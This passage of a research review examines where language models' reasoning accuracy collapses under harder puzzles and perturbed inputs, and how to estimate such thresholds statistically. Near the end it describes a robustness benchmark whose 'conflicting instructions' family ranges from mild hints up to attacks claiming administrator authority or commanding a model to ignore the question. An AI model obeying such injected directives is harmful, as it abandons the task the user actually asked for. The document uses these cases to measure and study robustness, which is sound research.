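The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which write a long chain of thought before answering, and their counterparts without this step. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator replayed every answer, and a single illegal move made it wrong.

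Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Using a long chain of thought, Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi nearly every time and the eight-disk one almost never. But it failed at River Crossing with just three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Long chains of thought delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. They also became shorter near the collapse, most clearly in OpenAI's o3-mini, although the models had plenty of tokens left.

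### The dispute over the puzzles

Critics argued that the models ran out of tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000. The prompt also told models to write out complete move lists while thinking, and a second copy in the answer would exceed 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the collapse begins at seven or eight disks, and they removed sizes above 12 from a revised version. An eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens, which supports their reply. They also found that with eight disks, the first wrong move comes around move 40 of 255.

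River Crossing had a more serious fault. The boat had two seats for up to three pairs and three seats for larger groups, but no solution exists for six or more pairs with three seats, so a model could only fail at those sizes. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them, explaining that six pairs need a four-seat boat, which changes the puzzle considerably. They noted that most models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable, so their main result for this puzzle stands. But because the boat size changes after three pairs, difficulty doesn't rise along a single scale.

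Another objection attributed the collapse to chance, but random token picks can't be the main cause. Models normally pick each token at random according to its probability, and a long list of random picks will eventually include a bad one. At temperature zero, a model always takes the most probable token instead. DeepSeek-R1 did worse at this setting. It failed every eight-disk attempt, whereas with random picks it solved 18.2% of them and failed completely only at nine disks.

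Shojaee and colleagues found that giving a model the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Critics suggested that the models already knew this famous method, so the researchers repeated the test with Checker Jumping and again saw no meaningful improvement. The Tower of Hanoi result is better evidence that models have trouble carrying out steps, because the method specifies each move. The Checker Jumping method is to try every legal move and back up from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution.

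Critics also asked why the models were not allowed to write a program to solve the puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to study unaided reasoning, which is a fair aim. But a product that can run code will have a different threshold from the model alone, and its users need to know the threshold for the product.

### Results on newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles with five or six levels each and tested six models. The strongest were GPT-5 Pro, which passed about 80% of the tests, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which passed over 70%. Both now have successors.

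The models still failed, but on harder problems than before, and the point of failure differed from puzzle to puzzle. On Boolean satisfiability, which asks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, GPT-5 Pro passed all six levels, while most other models failed from level three. On the Tower of Hanoi, GPT-5 Pro failed at level four, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. On the Water Jug puzzle, which requires measuring an exact volume with two jugs, all six models passed the first three levels, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth, and none passed the fifth.

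Utsho and colleagues describe this pattern as similar to a phase transition, but their design can't establish how sudden the failures were. They chose the levels by hand and described level five in advance as beyond typical models' capacity. The average pass rate fell most steeply between levels three and four, which may only mean that those two levels are far apart in difficulty. They also recorded results as pass or fail for each model, puzzle and level. If each entry records a single attempt, every failure will look abrupt, because there is no result between pass and fail.

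Some failures may not be failures of reasoning. Answers in the wrong format counted as failures, and only two of the six models passed the easiest Sudoku level. With so few passing, the Sudoku results need the same checks that River Crossing needed, on answer format and on whether the puzzles can be solved.

They also define a threshold very permissively, as the point where accuracy falls most steeply. Almost any falling curve has such a point. By this definition, model A has a "collapse threshold" at about 11.5 added sentences, where it still answers 74% of problems correctly.

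### Logical phase transitions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, looked for sudden failure in logic problems written in ordinary language. They first translated each problem into formal logic. Its complexity score is

complexity = √(weighted count of logical operators + γ × number of reasoning steps)

The operators are terms such as "and", "not", "if" and "all", and γ is the weight given to each step. The tests covered 16 models at temperature zero, ranging from small open models to GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.1.

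According to Zhang and colleagues, each model's accuracy stayed fairly stable over some ranges of complexity and dropped sharply within one or two others, ending near the one third expected from guessing. The accuracy of the smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, dropped once the complexity score exceeded 8. Asking for a chain of thought raised accuracy at nearly all levels of complexity but did not change where the drop began.

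Their results for Qwen2.5-7B in three bands of complexity look much less sudden (accuracy in %):

| Method | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.6 | 49.8 | 38.6 |
| Chain of thought | 75.5 | 58.4 | 39.4 |
| Chain of thought after extra training | 84.0 | 64.2 | 46.8 |

Direct answers lose 10.8 points between the first two bands and 11.2 between the last two. These averages show no sudden drop, though bands this wide could hide one. The table also shows why the start of a steep drop differs from a critical intensity. With a 50% cutoff, direct answers fail in the medium band and chain-of-thought answers fail only in the high band, even if both start to drop steeply at the same intensity.

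The complexity score predicts failure only loosely. Its correlation with accuracy is about −0.4, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. A modest correlation is expected if Zhang and colleagues computed it from single right-or-wrong answers, but it is not evidence of sudden failure. If complexity scores were spread evenly across the scale, a sudden drop in accuracy from 100% to one third at the midpoint would give a correlation of about −0.6, and a straight-line decline between the same two values would give about −0.4. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the transition points differ between models and need measuring separately for each.

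### How small errors add up

A language model's accuracy on long tasks can appear to drop suddenly even if its accuracy on each step declines gradually. In Sinha and colleagues' simple model, each step has the same chance p of being right and mistakes are never corrected, so the probability of completing L steps is p^L. The chance of completing 100 steps is 90% when p is 99.9%, but only 37% when p is 99%.

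In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of steps, which makes the effect more dramatic:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 1% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

The results in the last column stay high for a while and then plunge when plotted against the number of disks. This apparent sudden drop comes from the choice of axis, because the same results fall fastest at the start and then level off when plotted against the number of moves.

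Utsho and colleagues use this formula themselves, although it undermines their main hypothesis that genuine algorithmic reasoning degrades gradually while pattern matching collapses abruptly. A model that follows the right algorithm but makes one error per thousand moves would produce the results in the last column of the table, so we can't tell from a steep curve which kind of reasoning a model is using.

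A constant error rate does not fully explain the original puzzle results. If Claude's "nearly every time" with five disks means 95%, its accuracy per move was about 99.8%, or one error in 600 moves. At that rate, the formula predicts 66% success with eight disks, but Claude scored close to zero. A first error around move 40 suggests an error rate nearer to one in 40. Claude's moves seem to have become less reliable in larger puzzles, though not steadily, since it sometimes made more than 100 moves before its first error with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve.

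### From harder problems to perturbed ones

The harm from perturbations can compound in the same way. If stray sentences lower accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99%, success on a five-step problem falls only from 99.5% to 95%, but on a 100-step problem it falls from 90% to 37%. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that distractors do more harm on problems with more steps. A critical intensity measured on short problems is therefore probably too high for long ones.

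Thresholds don't transfer from one kind of task to another. How many stray sentences a model can tolerate can't be predicted from its failure at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Even between puzzles, the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues report over 50% accuracy on Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about 100 moves, but consistent failure on River Crossing puzzles of about ten. They suggest that the models had seen fewer River Crossing examples in training.

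Accuracy must eventually collapse as puzzles require longer solutions, because any solver that occasionally makes mistakes will fail on a long enough puzzle, and any solver with limited output will run out of room. Adding irrelevant sentences to a puzzle, however, does not make its solution longer, so a model that ignored them perfectly would stay equally accurate as long as the text fit in its context window. If accuracy collapses well before then, either the model has a weakness or the added text has changed the problem.

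### Noise that disappears when a model writes a token

Written chains of thought can also produce a flat stretch followed by a sharp drop. At each step, a model computes a score for every token and, at temperature zero, writes the one with the highest score. Suppose the right token scores 5 and its nearest rival scores 3. Internal noise that narrows this gap by 1.5 does not affect the output, because the model writes the same token and the next step starts from the same text. Noise that narrows it by 2.5 produces a wrong token, which remains in the text for all later steps.

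In *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) compared written chain of thought with latent chain of thought, in which a model passes a vector from step to step instead of writing tokens. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters, very small by current standards) to reason each way, and added random noise of increasing strength. On GSM8K, the written version's accuracy stayed flat at first and then fell sharply, while the latent version's accuracy fell from the start.

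They also prove that confidence protects against noise. If a model gives its top token a probability q, the gap between the two highest scores is at least ln(q/(1 − q)). This minimum gap is 4.6 when q is 99% but only 0.4 when q is 60%, so noise can disturb a step much more easily when the model is nearly undecided.

The experiment exaggerates the contrast because Zou and colleagues added noise at different places in the two versions. In the written version, they added it just before the model chose a token, where it could affect only that choice. In the latent version, they added it to the vector that the model passes to the next step. A fairer comparison would add equal noise to the same internal layers of both. The latent version also held up much better on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles where exploring several paths helps, so its steep early loss on GSM8K is partly due to the need for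 exact arithmetic.

Unlike this internal noise, typing errors and stray sentences stay in the prompt after the model writes a token, so they can affect every step. If they shift the scores only slightly and the right token still ranks first, a model that always picks the top token will still choose it. A model that samples tokens according to their probabilities can still make more errors. If the right token's probability falls from 99% to 95%, the model picks a wrong one five times as often.

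### Averages over different problems

A curve for a whole test set can be smooth even if the model fails abruptly on every single problem. Suppose that a model solves each of 100 problems until the number of stray sentences reaches that problem's own threshold, and always fails from then on. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 1 to 20 sentences, accuracy falls by five points with each added sentence. If they are all 10 or 11, accuracy falls from 100% to zero within two sentences. The curve simply counts the problems that have not yet failed:

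acc(x) = share of problems with a threshold above x

Models A and B could differ in this way. Among the problems each model solves in clean form, the middle half of the thresholds would lie between about 12 and 35 sentences for A and between about 14 and 18 for B.

This may be one reason why puzzles seem to produce more sudden failures than word problems. The standard eight-disk Tower of Hanoi is a single problem, so 25 attempts at it are repeats, whereas a GSM8K curve combines many problems of different lengths and wordings. Mixing can also make an average drop suddenly if the strongest level contains a different type of test.

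A smooth curve doesn't prove that individual problems have sharp thresholds, since the model may instead become gradually less reliable on each one. Repeated attempts can show which is happening. Suppose that accuracy at some intensity is 50% and a researcher makes ten attempts at each of four problems. The number of correct answers could be:

| Explanation | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
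|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each problem has its own sharp threshold | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The model is less reliable on every problem | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A test with one attempt per problem would give a score of about 50% in both cases. The difference matters to users because trying again is pointless in the first case but often helps in the second, if the user can recognise a correct answer.

### What a phase transition would require

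A phase transition is an abrupt change in a whole system at a critical value, as when ice melts. In theory, the change becomes perfectly sharp only as the system grows infinitely large. Boolean satisfiability is a well-studied example outside physics. Utsho and colleagues note that random problems with three variables in each condition are hardest at about 4.26 conditions per variable. Below that ratio almost all large problems have a solution, and above it almost none do. The switch becomes sharper as the number of variables grows.

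A similar claim about language models would need evidence that the drop narrows as some measure of size grows, such as the number of parameters or reasoning steps. Compounding errors don't produce a narrowing drop. If p stays constant, the number of steps must always rise about 22-fold for success to fall from 90% to 10%, which in the Tower of Hanoi means adding about four and a half disks, however good the model is. Zhang and colleagues don't show a narrowing drop either. In their Gemma results, larger models were more accurate across the whole range of complexity.

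A real jump would also remain a jump whether the axis showed disks, moves or the square root of a complexity score, whereas stretching the axis can make a steep slope gentle. Zhang and colleagues chose the square root because it correlated slightly more strongly with accuracy than the plain score did (−0.399 against −0.391). That is a reasonable way to choose a scale, but it isn't evidence for or against a jump.

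Researchers would also need to rule out a smooth decline. Zhang and colleagues allow each model one or more transition intervals, whose locations can differ between models, and any noisy falling curve has some stretches steeper than others. A fair check would be to locate the intervals using half of the problems and see whether they predict results on the other half better than a smooth curve does.

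On the present evidence, "steep decline" is a safer description than "phase transition". The case for a phase transition would be stronger if something besides accuracy changed at the same point. The shortened chains of thought in the puzzle study are the best candidate so far, because they suggest that the models began to work differently and did not just make the same mistakes more often.

### Why steepness matters for a threshold

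A gradual decline gives some warning. When the number of added sentences rises from 5 to 10, model A's accuracy falls 14 points, and a company that regularly checks a sample of answers has a good chance of noticing. Model B's accuracy falls only 2 points over the same range, too few to detect in a sample of 100, and then falls 32 more with the next five sentences. Anyone who relies on a model like B therefore has to monitor the inputs as well as accuracy, and keep the inputs well below the threshold.

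The right remedy depends on what causes the decline. If errors compound at 1% per step, dividing a 100-step task into ten blocks, checking each block and retrying any failed block once would raise the success rate from 37% to about 91%, assuming the checks catch every error. If the model always fails on certain problems once they contain enough stray text, retrying won't help, and it makes more sense to clean the input or pass those problems to a person.

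## How accurately can a threshold be estimated?

Researchers estimate a critical intensity from a limited number of answers, so a different sample of problems would give a different value. There are two main methods. Researchers can test levels in increasing order and take the first whose measured accuracy is below the cutoff, or they can fit a smooth curve to the results at all levels and find where it crosses the cutoff, with an interval to show the uncertainty.

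### False thresholds

The first method is simple, but it often finds a threshold where none exists. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, use a version with 20 trials per level, up to eight levels and a rule that a level fails if accuracy is below 95%. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 97% at every level, so the perturbation does no harm at all. The model passes a level if it gets at least 19 of the 20 answers right:

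P(20 right) = 0.97²⁰ = 0.544

P(19 right) = 20 × 0.03 × 0.97¹⁹ = 0.336

The two probabilities add up to 0.88, so the model fails a given level with probability 0.12. If the levels are independent, it passes all eight with probability 0.88⁸, or 0.36. The test therefore reports a threshold that does not exist with probability 0.64. This false threshold may also be very low, since the model has a 32% chance of failing at least one of the first three levels. If testing stops at the first failure, the results won't show the model recovering at the next level.

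More trials help surprisingly slowly, because 97% is so close to the cutoff:

| Trials per level | Chance of failing one level | Chance of a false threshold over eight levels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 64% |
| 100 | 8% | 49% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 4% |

Testing more levels raises the chance of a false threshold, which reaches 87% with 16 levels of 20 trials each. A researcher who adds levels to locate a threshold more precisely will therefore tend to report a lower one, and thresholds from studies with different numbers of levels are not comparable even if the studies use the same cutoff.

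Requiring two consecutive failures reduces the 64% to about 9%, but it makes a real drop in accuracy easier to miss. A model whose accuracy has fallen to 90% still passes a 20-trial level 39% of the time, and it now has to fail twice in a row for the drop to be detected. Retesting a failed level on a few hundred new problems is better if the budget allows.

Taking the first noise level where accuracy falls below a cutoff is much safer when accuracy is perfect before the drop. For example, *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) disturbs the numbers that models compute internally, tests the models on simple comprehension questions, and uses the first noise level with accuracy below 95% as an upper bound. All the models answered perfectly until the noise passed a certain strength, and a model that is always right can't fall below the cutoff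 by chance.

### What 20 or 300 trials can show

A model that gets 19 of 20 answers right has a measured accuracy of 0.95, but the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 0.76 to 0.99, so it might be wrong about once in four answers or once in a hundred. This interval comes from Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. The more familiar method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.85 to 1.05, even though accuracy can't exceed 1. If the model gets all 20 answers right, the familiar method gives an interval of zero width, which would rule out any true accuracy below 1, while Wilson's interval starts at 0.84.

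*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for this reason. The choice matters less in larger tests. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 264 successes out of 300, where the normal-approximation interval is 0.843 to 0.917 and the Wilson interval is 0.838 to 0.912.

Even a perfect score on 20 trials is weak evidence that a model meets a 95% cutoff, because a model at exactly 95% gets all 20 right 36% of the time. To work out how many failure-free trials a stricter claim needs, suppose that the true reliability is only 99%. The probability of n correct answers in a row is then 0.99ⁿ. To support a reliability of at least 99% with 95% confidence, n must be large enough to make this probability 5% or less:

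n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1

Showing with 95% confidence that a model is at least 99% reliable takes 299 trials without a failure. It takes 59 for 95% reliability and 2,995 for 99.9%. If one answer is wrong, the requirement for 99% rises to 473.

These figures apply to one level. To claim 99% reliability at all eight levels with 95% confidence overall, a researcher could divide the 5% risk of error equally among the levels. Each level then needs 505 failure-free trials, or 4,040 in total. The trials must also use different problems, drawn from the kind that users will ask. Asking the same problem 299 times only supports a claim about that problem.

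### Fitting a curve

A fitted curve uses the results at all levels, so a chance error at one level shifts it only slightly. A common choice is the logistic curve, which METR uses for its time horizons. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) writes it for a dose d as 1/(1 + e^−(α + β ln d)), so fitting α and β gives a half-effect dose of e^(−α/β).

How precisely a study can locate a threshold depends on how steep the curve is. As a rough guide,

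error in threshold ≈ error in accuracy / slope of the curve

An invented model, A, has a cutoff at 80% of baseline and is tested on 100 problems near the point where its accuracy crosses that cutoff. Its measured accuracy is uncertain by about 8 points either way and falls about 3.1 points per added sentence, so its threshold is 10 sentences, give or take 2.6. A second invented model, B, tested the same way, loses 8.6 points per sentence, so its threshold of 13.5 sentences is uncertain by only about one. With 20 problems, the uncertainties grow to about 5.7 and 2.3 sentences, which is too large to tell the two models apart. These figures treat the cutoff as known, but it is a percentage of the measured baseline, which has its own error.

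The steeper curve is easier to locate only if some of the tested levels are close to the drop. If a researcher tests model B only at 5 and 20 sentences, its accuracy is 90% at 5 and 13% at 20, and the estimated crossing depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

Curve fitting can also produce a threshold from data that contain none. For the model with 97% accuracy at every level, a fit may place the threshold far beyond the highest tested level, and readers need to know that the data show no decline. *D2ML* (2026), a drug-screening study, addresses the same problem with half-effect doses by giving each compound a probability of being inactive, calculated from the width of the interval around its half-effect dose and how far the fitted curve departs from a flat line. Studies of language models could calculate a similar probability.

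A fit can also go wrong if the curve has the wrong shape. *Evaluating Bias Reduction Methods in Binary Emax Model for Reliable Dose-Response Estimation* (2025) includes a simulation with 600 outcomes at six doses from 0 to 80, in which the true response peaks near 40 and then declines. The fitted curve could only rise and level off. Over 200 repetitions, the fit was numerically stable and showed no sign of a problem, but the estimated half-effect dose was often above the highest dose tested. Plotting the raw accuracies beside the fitted curve would usually reveal the mismatch in shape.

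### Injected text in recursive loops

Kaplanski's study of recursive loops is the most thorough attempt so far to fit a dose-response curve to a language model's behaviour. In the study, GPT-4o mini continued its own earlier text for 30 steps. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted a passage from a late stage of another run, cut to a set number of tokens. The passage contained no hostile instruction and looked like a plausible part of the text. He then converted the recent text at each step into a vector and sorted the vectors into 12 groups by similarity.

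For each run with an insertion, Kaplanski made two undisturbed runs from the same starting text. The first served as the comparison, and the second showed that undisturbed runs differ by chance 35% of the time.

The main experiment had 200 runs at each of eight doses. In these results, the loop kept only its most recent 12,000 characters:

| Inserted tokens | Ended in a different group from the undisturbed run (95% interval) | Excess over undisturbed pairs | Changed group at once and stayed there |
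|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% (35–48) | 7 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% (44–58) | 16 points | 7.0% |
| 80 | 57.5% (51–64) | 23 points | 3.5% |
| 200 | 62.0% (55–68) | 27 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% (60–73) | 32 points | 16.0% |

The first percentage column crosses 50% between 20 and 50 tokens. Kaplanski estimated the crossing in three ways and got 36, 41 and 52 tokens, so he gives the half-effect dose as about 40. An earlier experiment with four doses and 50 runs per dose gave an estimate near 150 tokens.

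The agreement between the three estimates makes the result look more precise than it is, because all three use the same data. The 200 runs at each dose came from only five families of prompts, such as philosophical questions and practical advice. When Kaplanski resampled whole families to see how much the estimate depended on them, the 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 242 tokens. That interval is itself crude, because there are only 126 ways to draw five families from five with repeats. It also starts below the tested range of 20 to 400 tokens, so it fails his own criterion for a localised threshold, which requires the whole interval to lie within that range. He nevertheless counts the criterion as met.

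Much of the effect at 40 tokens is ordinary randomness. At 50 tokens, the excess over undisturbed pairs is only 16 points, and it does not reach 50 points at any tested dose.

The threshold also depends on whether the change has to last. When the texts were grouped more permissively, 48% of runs changed group immediately after an 80-token insertion and 58% did after a 120-token insertion, so the half-effect dose for an immediate change was about 100 tokens. The share of runs that changed group and stayed there never exceeded 41%, so a lasting change had no half-effect dose in the tested range.

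When the loop kept its full history, the half-effect dose for leaving the starting group for good was about 400 tokens. The share of runs that stayed in the group they first moved to reached half at 1,500 tokens, but its interval was 41% to 61%, so Kaplanski gives only a rough threshold of between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. The half-effect dose for one kind of loop can therefore be about 40, 100, 400 or 1,500 tokens, or not exist at all, depending on the definition and on how much history the loop keeps.

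None of these is a threshold for reasoning, because the experiment measures where a text ends up, and the texts had no right answers to check. A loop may move to a new subject and reason well about it, or stay on the same one and repeat a mistake. Nearly all the results also come from one small model, with a partial replication on GPT-4.1 nano from the same company. The method is more useful than the numbers, particularly the second undisturbed run, which studies of reasoning could easily add.

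### How many samples have to be right?

Because models usually pick tokens partly at random, researchers who make several attempts at a problem need a rule for when it counts as solved. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) compare three such rules. They interrupted models' chains of thought at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of their length and changed what the model had written, for example by inserting random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or a false mathematical claim. The same model then continued from that point eight times. Under the three rules, a problem counts as solved if at least one, a majority (five or more) or all eight of the continuations are right.

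They preferred the majority rule because one unlucky sample has less influence on it. But the three rules give very different results for the same underlying accuracy. If each attempt at a problem is independent, the probabilities are:

| Accuracy per attempt | At least one of eight | Majority of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 36% | 0.4% |
| 70% | Over 99.9% | 81% | 6% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 99.5% | 43% |
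| 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 78% |

A model that is right on 90% of attempts looks almost perfect if a majority of eight attempts must be right, but unreliable if all eight must be. The majority rule also makes a decline look steeper. When accuracy per attempt falls from 90% to 50%, the majority score falls from 99.5% to 36%.

The choice of scoring rule can greatly change a critical intensity. Suppose model A's curve gives its accuracy per attempt, all problems are equally hard, and the cutoff is a score of 80%. The critical intensity is then about 2 added sentences if all eight attempts must be right, 13 if a majority must be, and 42 if one is enough. The rule should match how people will use the model. The majority rule suits a system that generates eight answers and takes a vote. A user who receives a single answer needs to know the accuracy per attempt, which is 90% in the third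 row of the table.

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic. With the majority rule, they found near-perfect recovery in most cases. The smallest model recovered least well, and earlier changes generally did more harm. When the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with reasoning between them, the two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy.

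Paraphrasing the chain of thought, which was meant to be harmless, caused the most consistent loss. It reduced the share of sentences expressing doubt, such as "let me check", from about 15% to about 8%. Expressing doubt seems to help models recover. When the start of an unrelated chain of thought was inserted at the 10% point, adding the word "Wait" after it raised the share of logic problems solved by majority by 20.5 percentage points.

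Recovery can take many extra tokens even when accuracy hardly changes. The Wikipedia paragraph made the chain of thought 167% longer for QwQ-32B and 665% longer for the smallest model, not counting the inserted text. A service that limits output length could therefore start to fail at an intensity that causes almost no loss of accuracy in these tests.

The scores also depend on how the researchers chose the problems. They used only problems that every model had solved without interventions, to ensure that any later errors came from the interventions. But if a model answers partly at random and solves a problem 80% of the time, it will often pass this filter and can still get the same problem wrong later by chance. Continuing some chains unchanged would show how many errors occur without an intervention.

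### Better designs

Repeated attempts show how reliable a model is on each problem, but they are no substitute for new problems when estimating accuracy. Suppose accuracy at some level is 50% and the budget allows 800 answers. If each problem is either always right or always wrong, eight attempts at each of 100 problems measure accuracy to within about 10 points, no better than one attempt at each. Single attempts at 800 different problems would measure it to within 3.5 points. A sensible compromise is to use many problems and repeat only enough of them to tell fixed failures from random ones.

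Testing the same problems with and without the perturbation also gives a more precise estimate than using two separate sets. Suppose a model solves 180 of 200 clean problems and 168 of 200 perturbed ones, a drop of 6 percentage points. If these were two different sets of problems, the uncertainty would be about 6.6 points either way, and the drop could easily be due to chance. If they are the same problems, and 14 changed from right to wrong while 2 changed from wrong to right, the uncertainty is only about 3.8 points either way.

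*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of altered French texts, uses pairs of this kind at a low and a high intensity. It makes 48 comparisons between original and altered versions, one for each combination of six models, two intensities and four measures. If the changes had no effect, about two of the 48 would look significant at the usual 5% level. The study therefore applies Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are many comparisons.

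Researchers can estimate a threshold's uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw problems at random from their data, allowing repeats, until they have as many as in the original set. They then recalculate the threshold and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting thresholds forms a 95% interval. Each problem should be drawn with all its perturbed versions and repeated attempts. These tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as separate would make the interval too narrow. If several questions share a passage, the passage should be the unit drawn, as it is for one of the reading tests in the French study.

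The bootstrap works for both ways of finding a threshold, and it would quickly show how unstable many first-failure thresholds are. But it can't reveal failures that are absent from the data. If all 20 answers at a level are right, every draw will also contain 20 right answers.

Researchers can also choose the levels as they go. Experiments on human perception often use a staircase, which makes the task harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) explains that this takes fewer trials than testing fixed levels when only one threshold is needed. With equal steps, the staircase settles around the level where half the answers are right.

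A researcher can target other cutoffs by using unequal steps. If the researcher adds u sentences after a correct answer and removes v after a wrong one, the average movement at accuracy p is pu − (1 − p)v, which is zero when p = v/(u + v). For an 80% cutoff, v must be four times u, such as adding one sentence after each correct answer and removing four after each wrong one. For a 95% cutoff, v must be 19 times u. Each trial should use a new, randomly chosen problem so that a run of easy problems doesn't push the staircase too high.

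A more flexible approach is to keep a list of plausible curves and test at the level where they disagree most. If a model might behave like A or like B, testing it with 5 added sentences reveals little, because the two curves predict 92% and 90%. With 20 sentences they predict 49% and 13%, so a few dozen problems will usually be enough to tell which curve the model follows. *Bayesian adaptive design for neural recruitment curves* (2026), which examines how responses to nerve stimulation grow with its strength, compares such designs by how many stimuli they need to bring the error below 2% for the threshold and 10% for the whole curve. Studies of language models could likewise compare designs by how many problems they need to reach a given error.

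*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) applies adaptive testing to language models. It searches for requests that a model handles about half the time, by combining plain requests with features that make them harder. It places models and requests on one scale, where the chance of success depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the request's difficulty. Tests near 50% are the most informative about a model's position on that scale, but they are a poor basis for estimating a 95% cutoff, because the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the success curve between 50% and 95%.

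Adaptive methods can miss a dip in accuracy between the levels they test, just as a binary search can. A first pass with about 20 problems at every level reduces this risk and shows roughly where accuracy starts to fall. The researcher can then run most of the tests on new problems at two or three levels around the cutoff, and calculate the final accuracy from those new problems alone.

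## How do thresholds differ between types of perturbation?

A model has a separate critical intensity for each type of perturbation, and the list of these values is its threshold profile. One model might tolerate misspellings in a fifth of the words but fail after two irrelevant sentences, while another might tolerate the irrelevant sentences but fail on the misspellings. Which thresholds matter most depends on how the model is used, since scanned letters can contain misspellings and messages from strangers can contain conflicting instructions.

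Two studies have measured such profiles on reasoning problems. Golsefid changed school arithmetic problems in seven ways, and Islam and colleagues varied three features of logic problems.

### Seven kinds of change to arithmetic problems

Golsefid started from 100 GSM8K problems, the same ones that an earlier benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, turned into templates. A language model wrote altered versions of each problem, and 4,473 of them passed the validity checks. They belong to seven families:

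| Family | What rises with the level | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | How far the wording departs from the original | 573 |
| Noise | Density of misspellings and other corruption | 751 |
| Formatting | Disruption of the layout, with every word kept | 818 |
| Irrelevant context | Amount of distracting text, and how hard it is to tell from the problem | 605 |
| Extra length | Amount of on-topic but unnecessary text | 737 |
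| Conflicting instructions | Explicitness of the conflict | 600 |
| Unanswerable questions | Nothing, since the levels are categories | 389 |

Each family of perturbations has levels 1 to 5. For conflicting instructions, the levels are the five tiers of directive, from mild suggestions to attacks that claim administrator authority. For paraphrases, noise, formatting and both kinds of added text, the level depends on the surface-change score, and each family has its own score ranges. The same level therefore means different things in different families. Two models can be fairly compared at level 3 of noise, but a model that fails at level 2 of noise and level 4 of formatting isn't necessarily twice as tolerant of formatting changes.

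A model fails at a level if its accuracy there is below 80% of its own baseline. These are the critical levels for the four models, where ">5" means that a model stayed above its cutoff throughout:

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Cutoff | 78.4% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 57.8% |
| Paraphrase | >5 | >5 | >5 | >5 |
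| Noise | >5 | >5 | >5 | 2 |
| Formatting | >5 | >5 | >5 | >5 |
| Irrelevant context | >5 | >5 | 1 | >5 |
| Extra length | >5 | >5 | 3 | >5 |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

o4-mini and GPT-4o mini score less than nine points apart on the original problems, but their robustness profiles differ more than that gap suggests. o4-mini stays above its cutoff at every level of paraphrase, noise, formatting and added text, while GPT-4o mini fails at the lowest level of irrelevant context. Under conflicting instructions, GPT-4o mini fails at level 2, where the added text only hints at a wrong operation, and o4-mini stays above its cutoff until level 5.

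GPT-4o mini copes with noise but fails on added text, while the reverse is true of phi4-mini, so neither model is more robust to both types of perturbation.

Golsefid also calculates a weighted accuracy called stability:

stability = Σ(correctness × surface-change score) / Σ(surface-change score)

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an answer to a problem with a surface-change score of 0.4 counts four times as much as an answer to one with a score of 0.1. Models with the same thresholds can differ in stability. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash have identical profiles, but their stability under conflicting instructions is 0.87 and 0.74, respectively. The perturbation on which a model fails earliest is not always the one on which it is least stable. GPT-4o mini fails earliest on irrelevant context, but its stability is 0.68 there and slightly lower, at 0.65, with extra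 length.

The weighting makes less sense for conflicting instructions, because the surface-change score depends on the amount of added text, not on how forceful it is. A long, polite suggestion therefore counts more than a short command to ignore the question.

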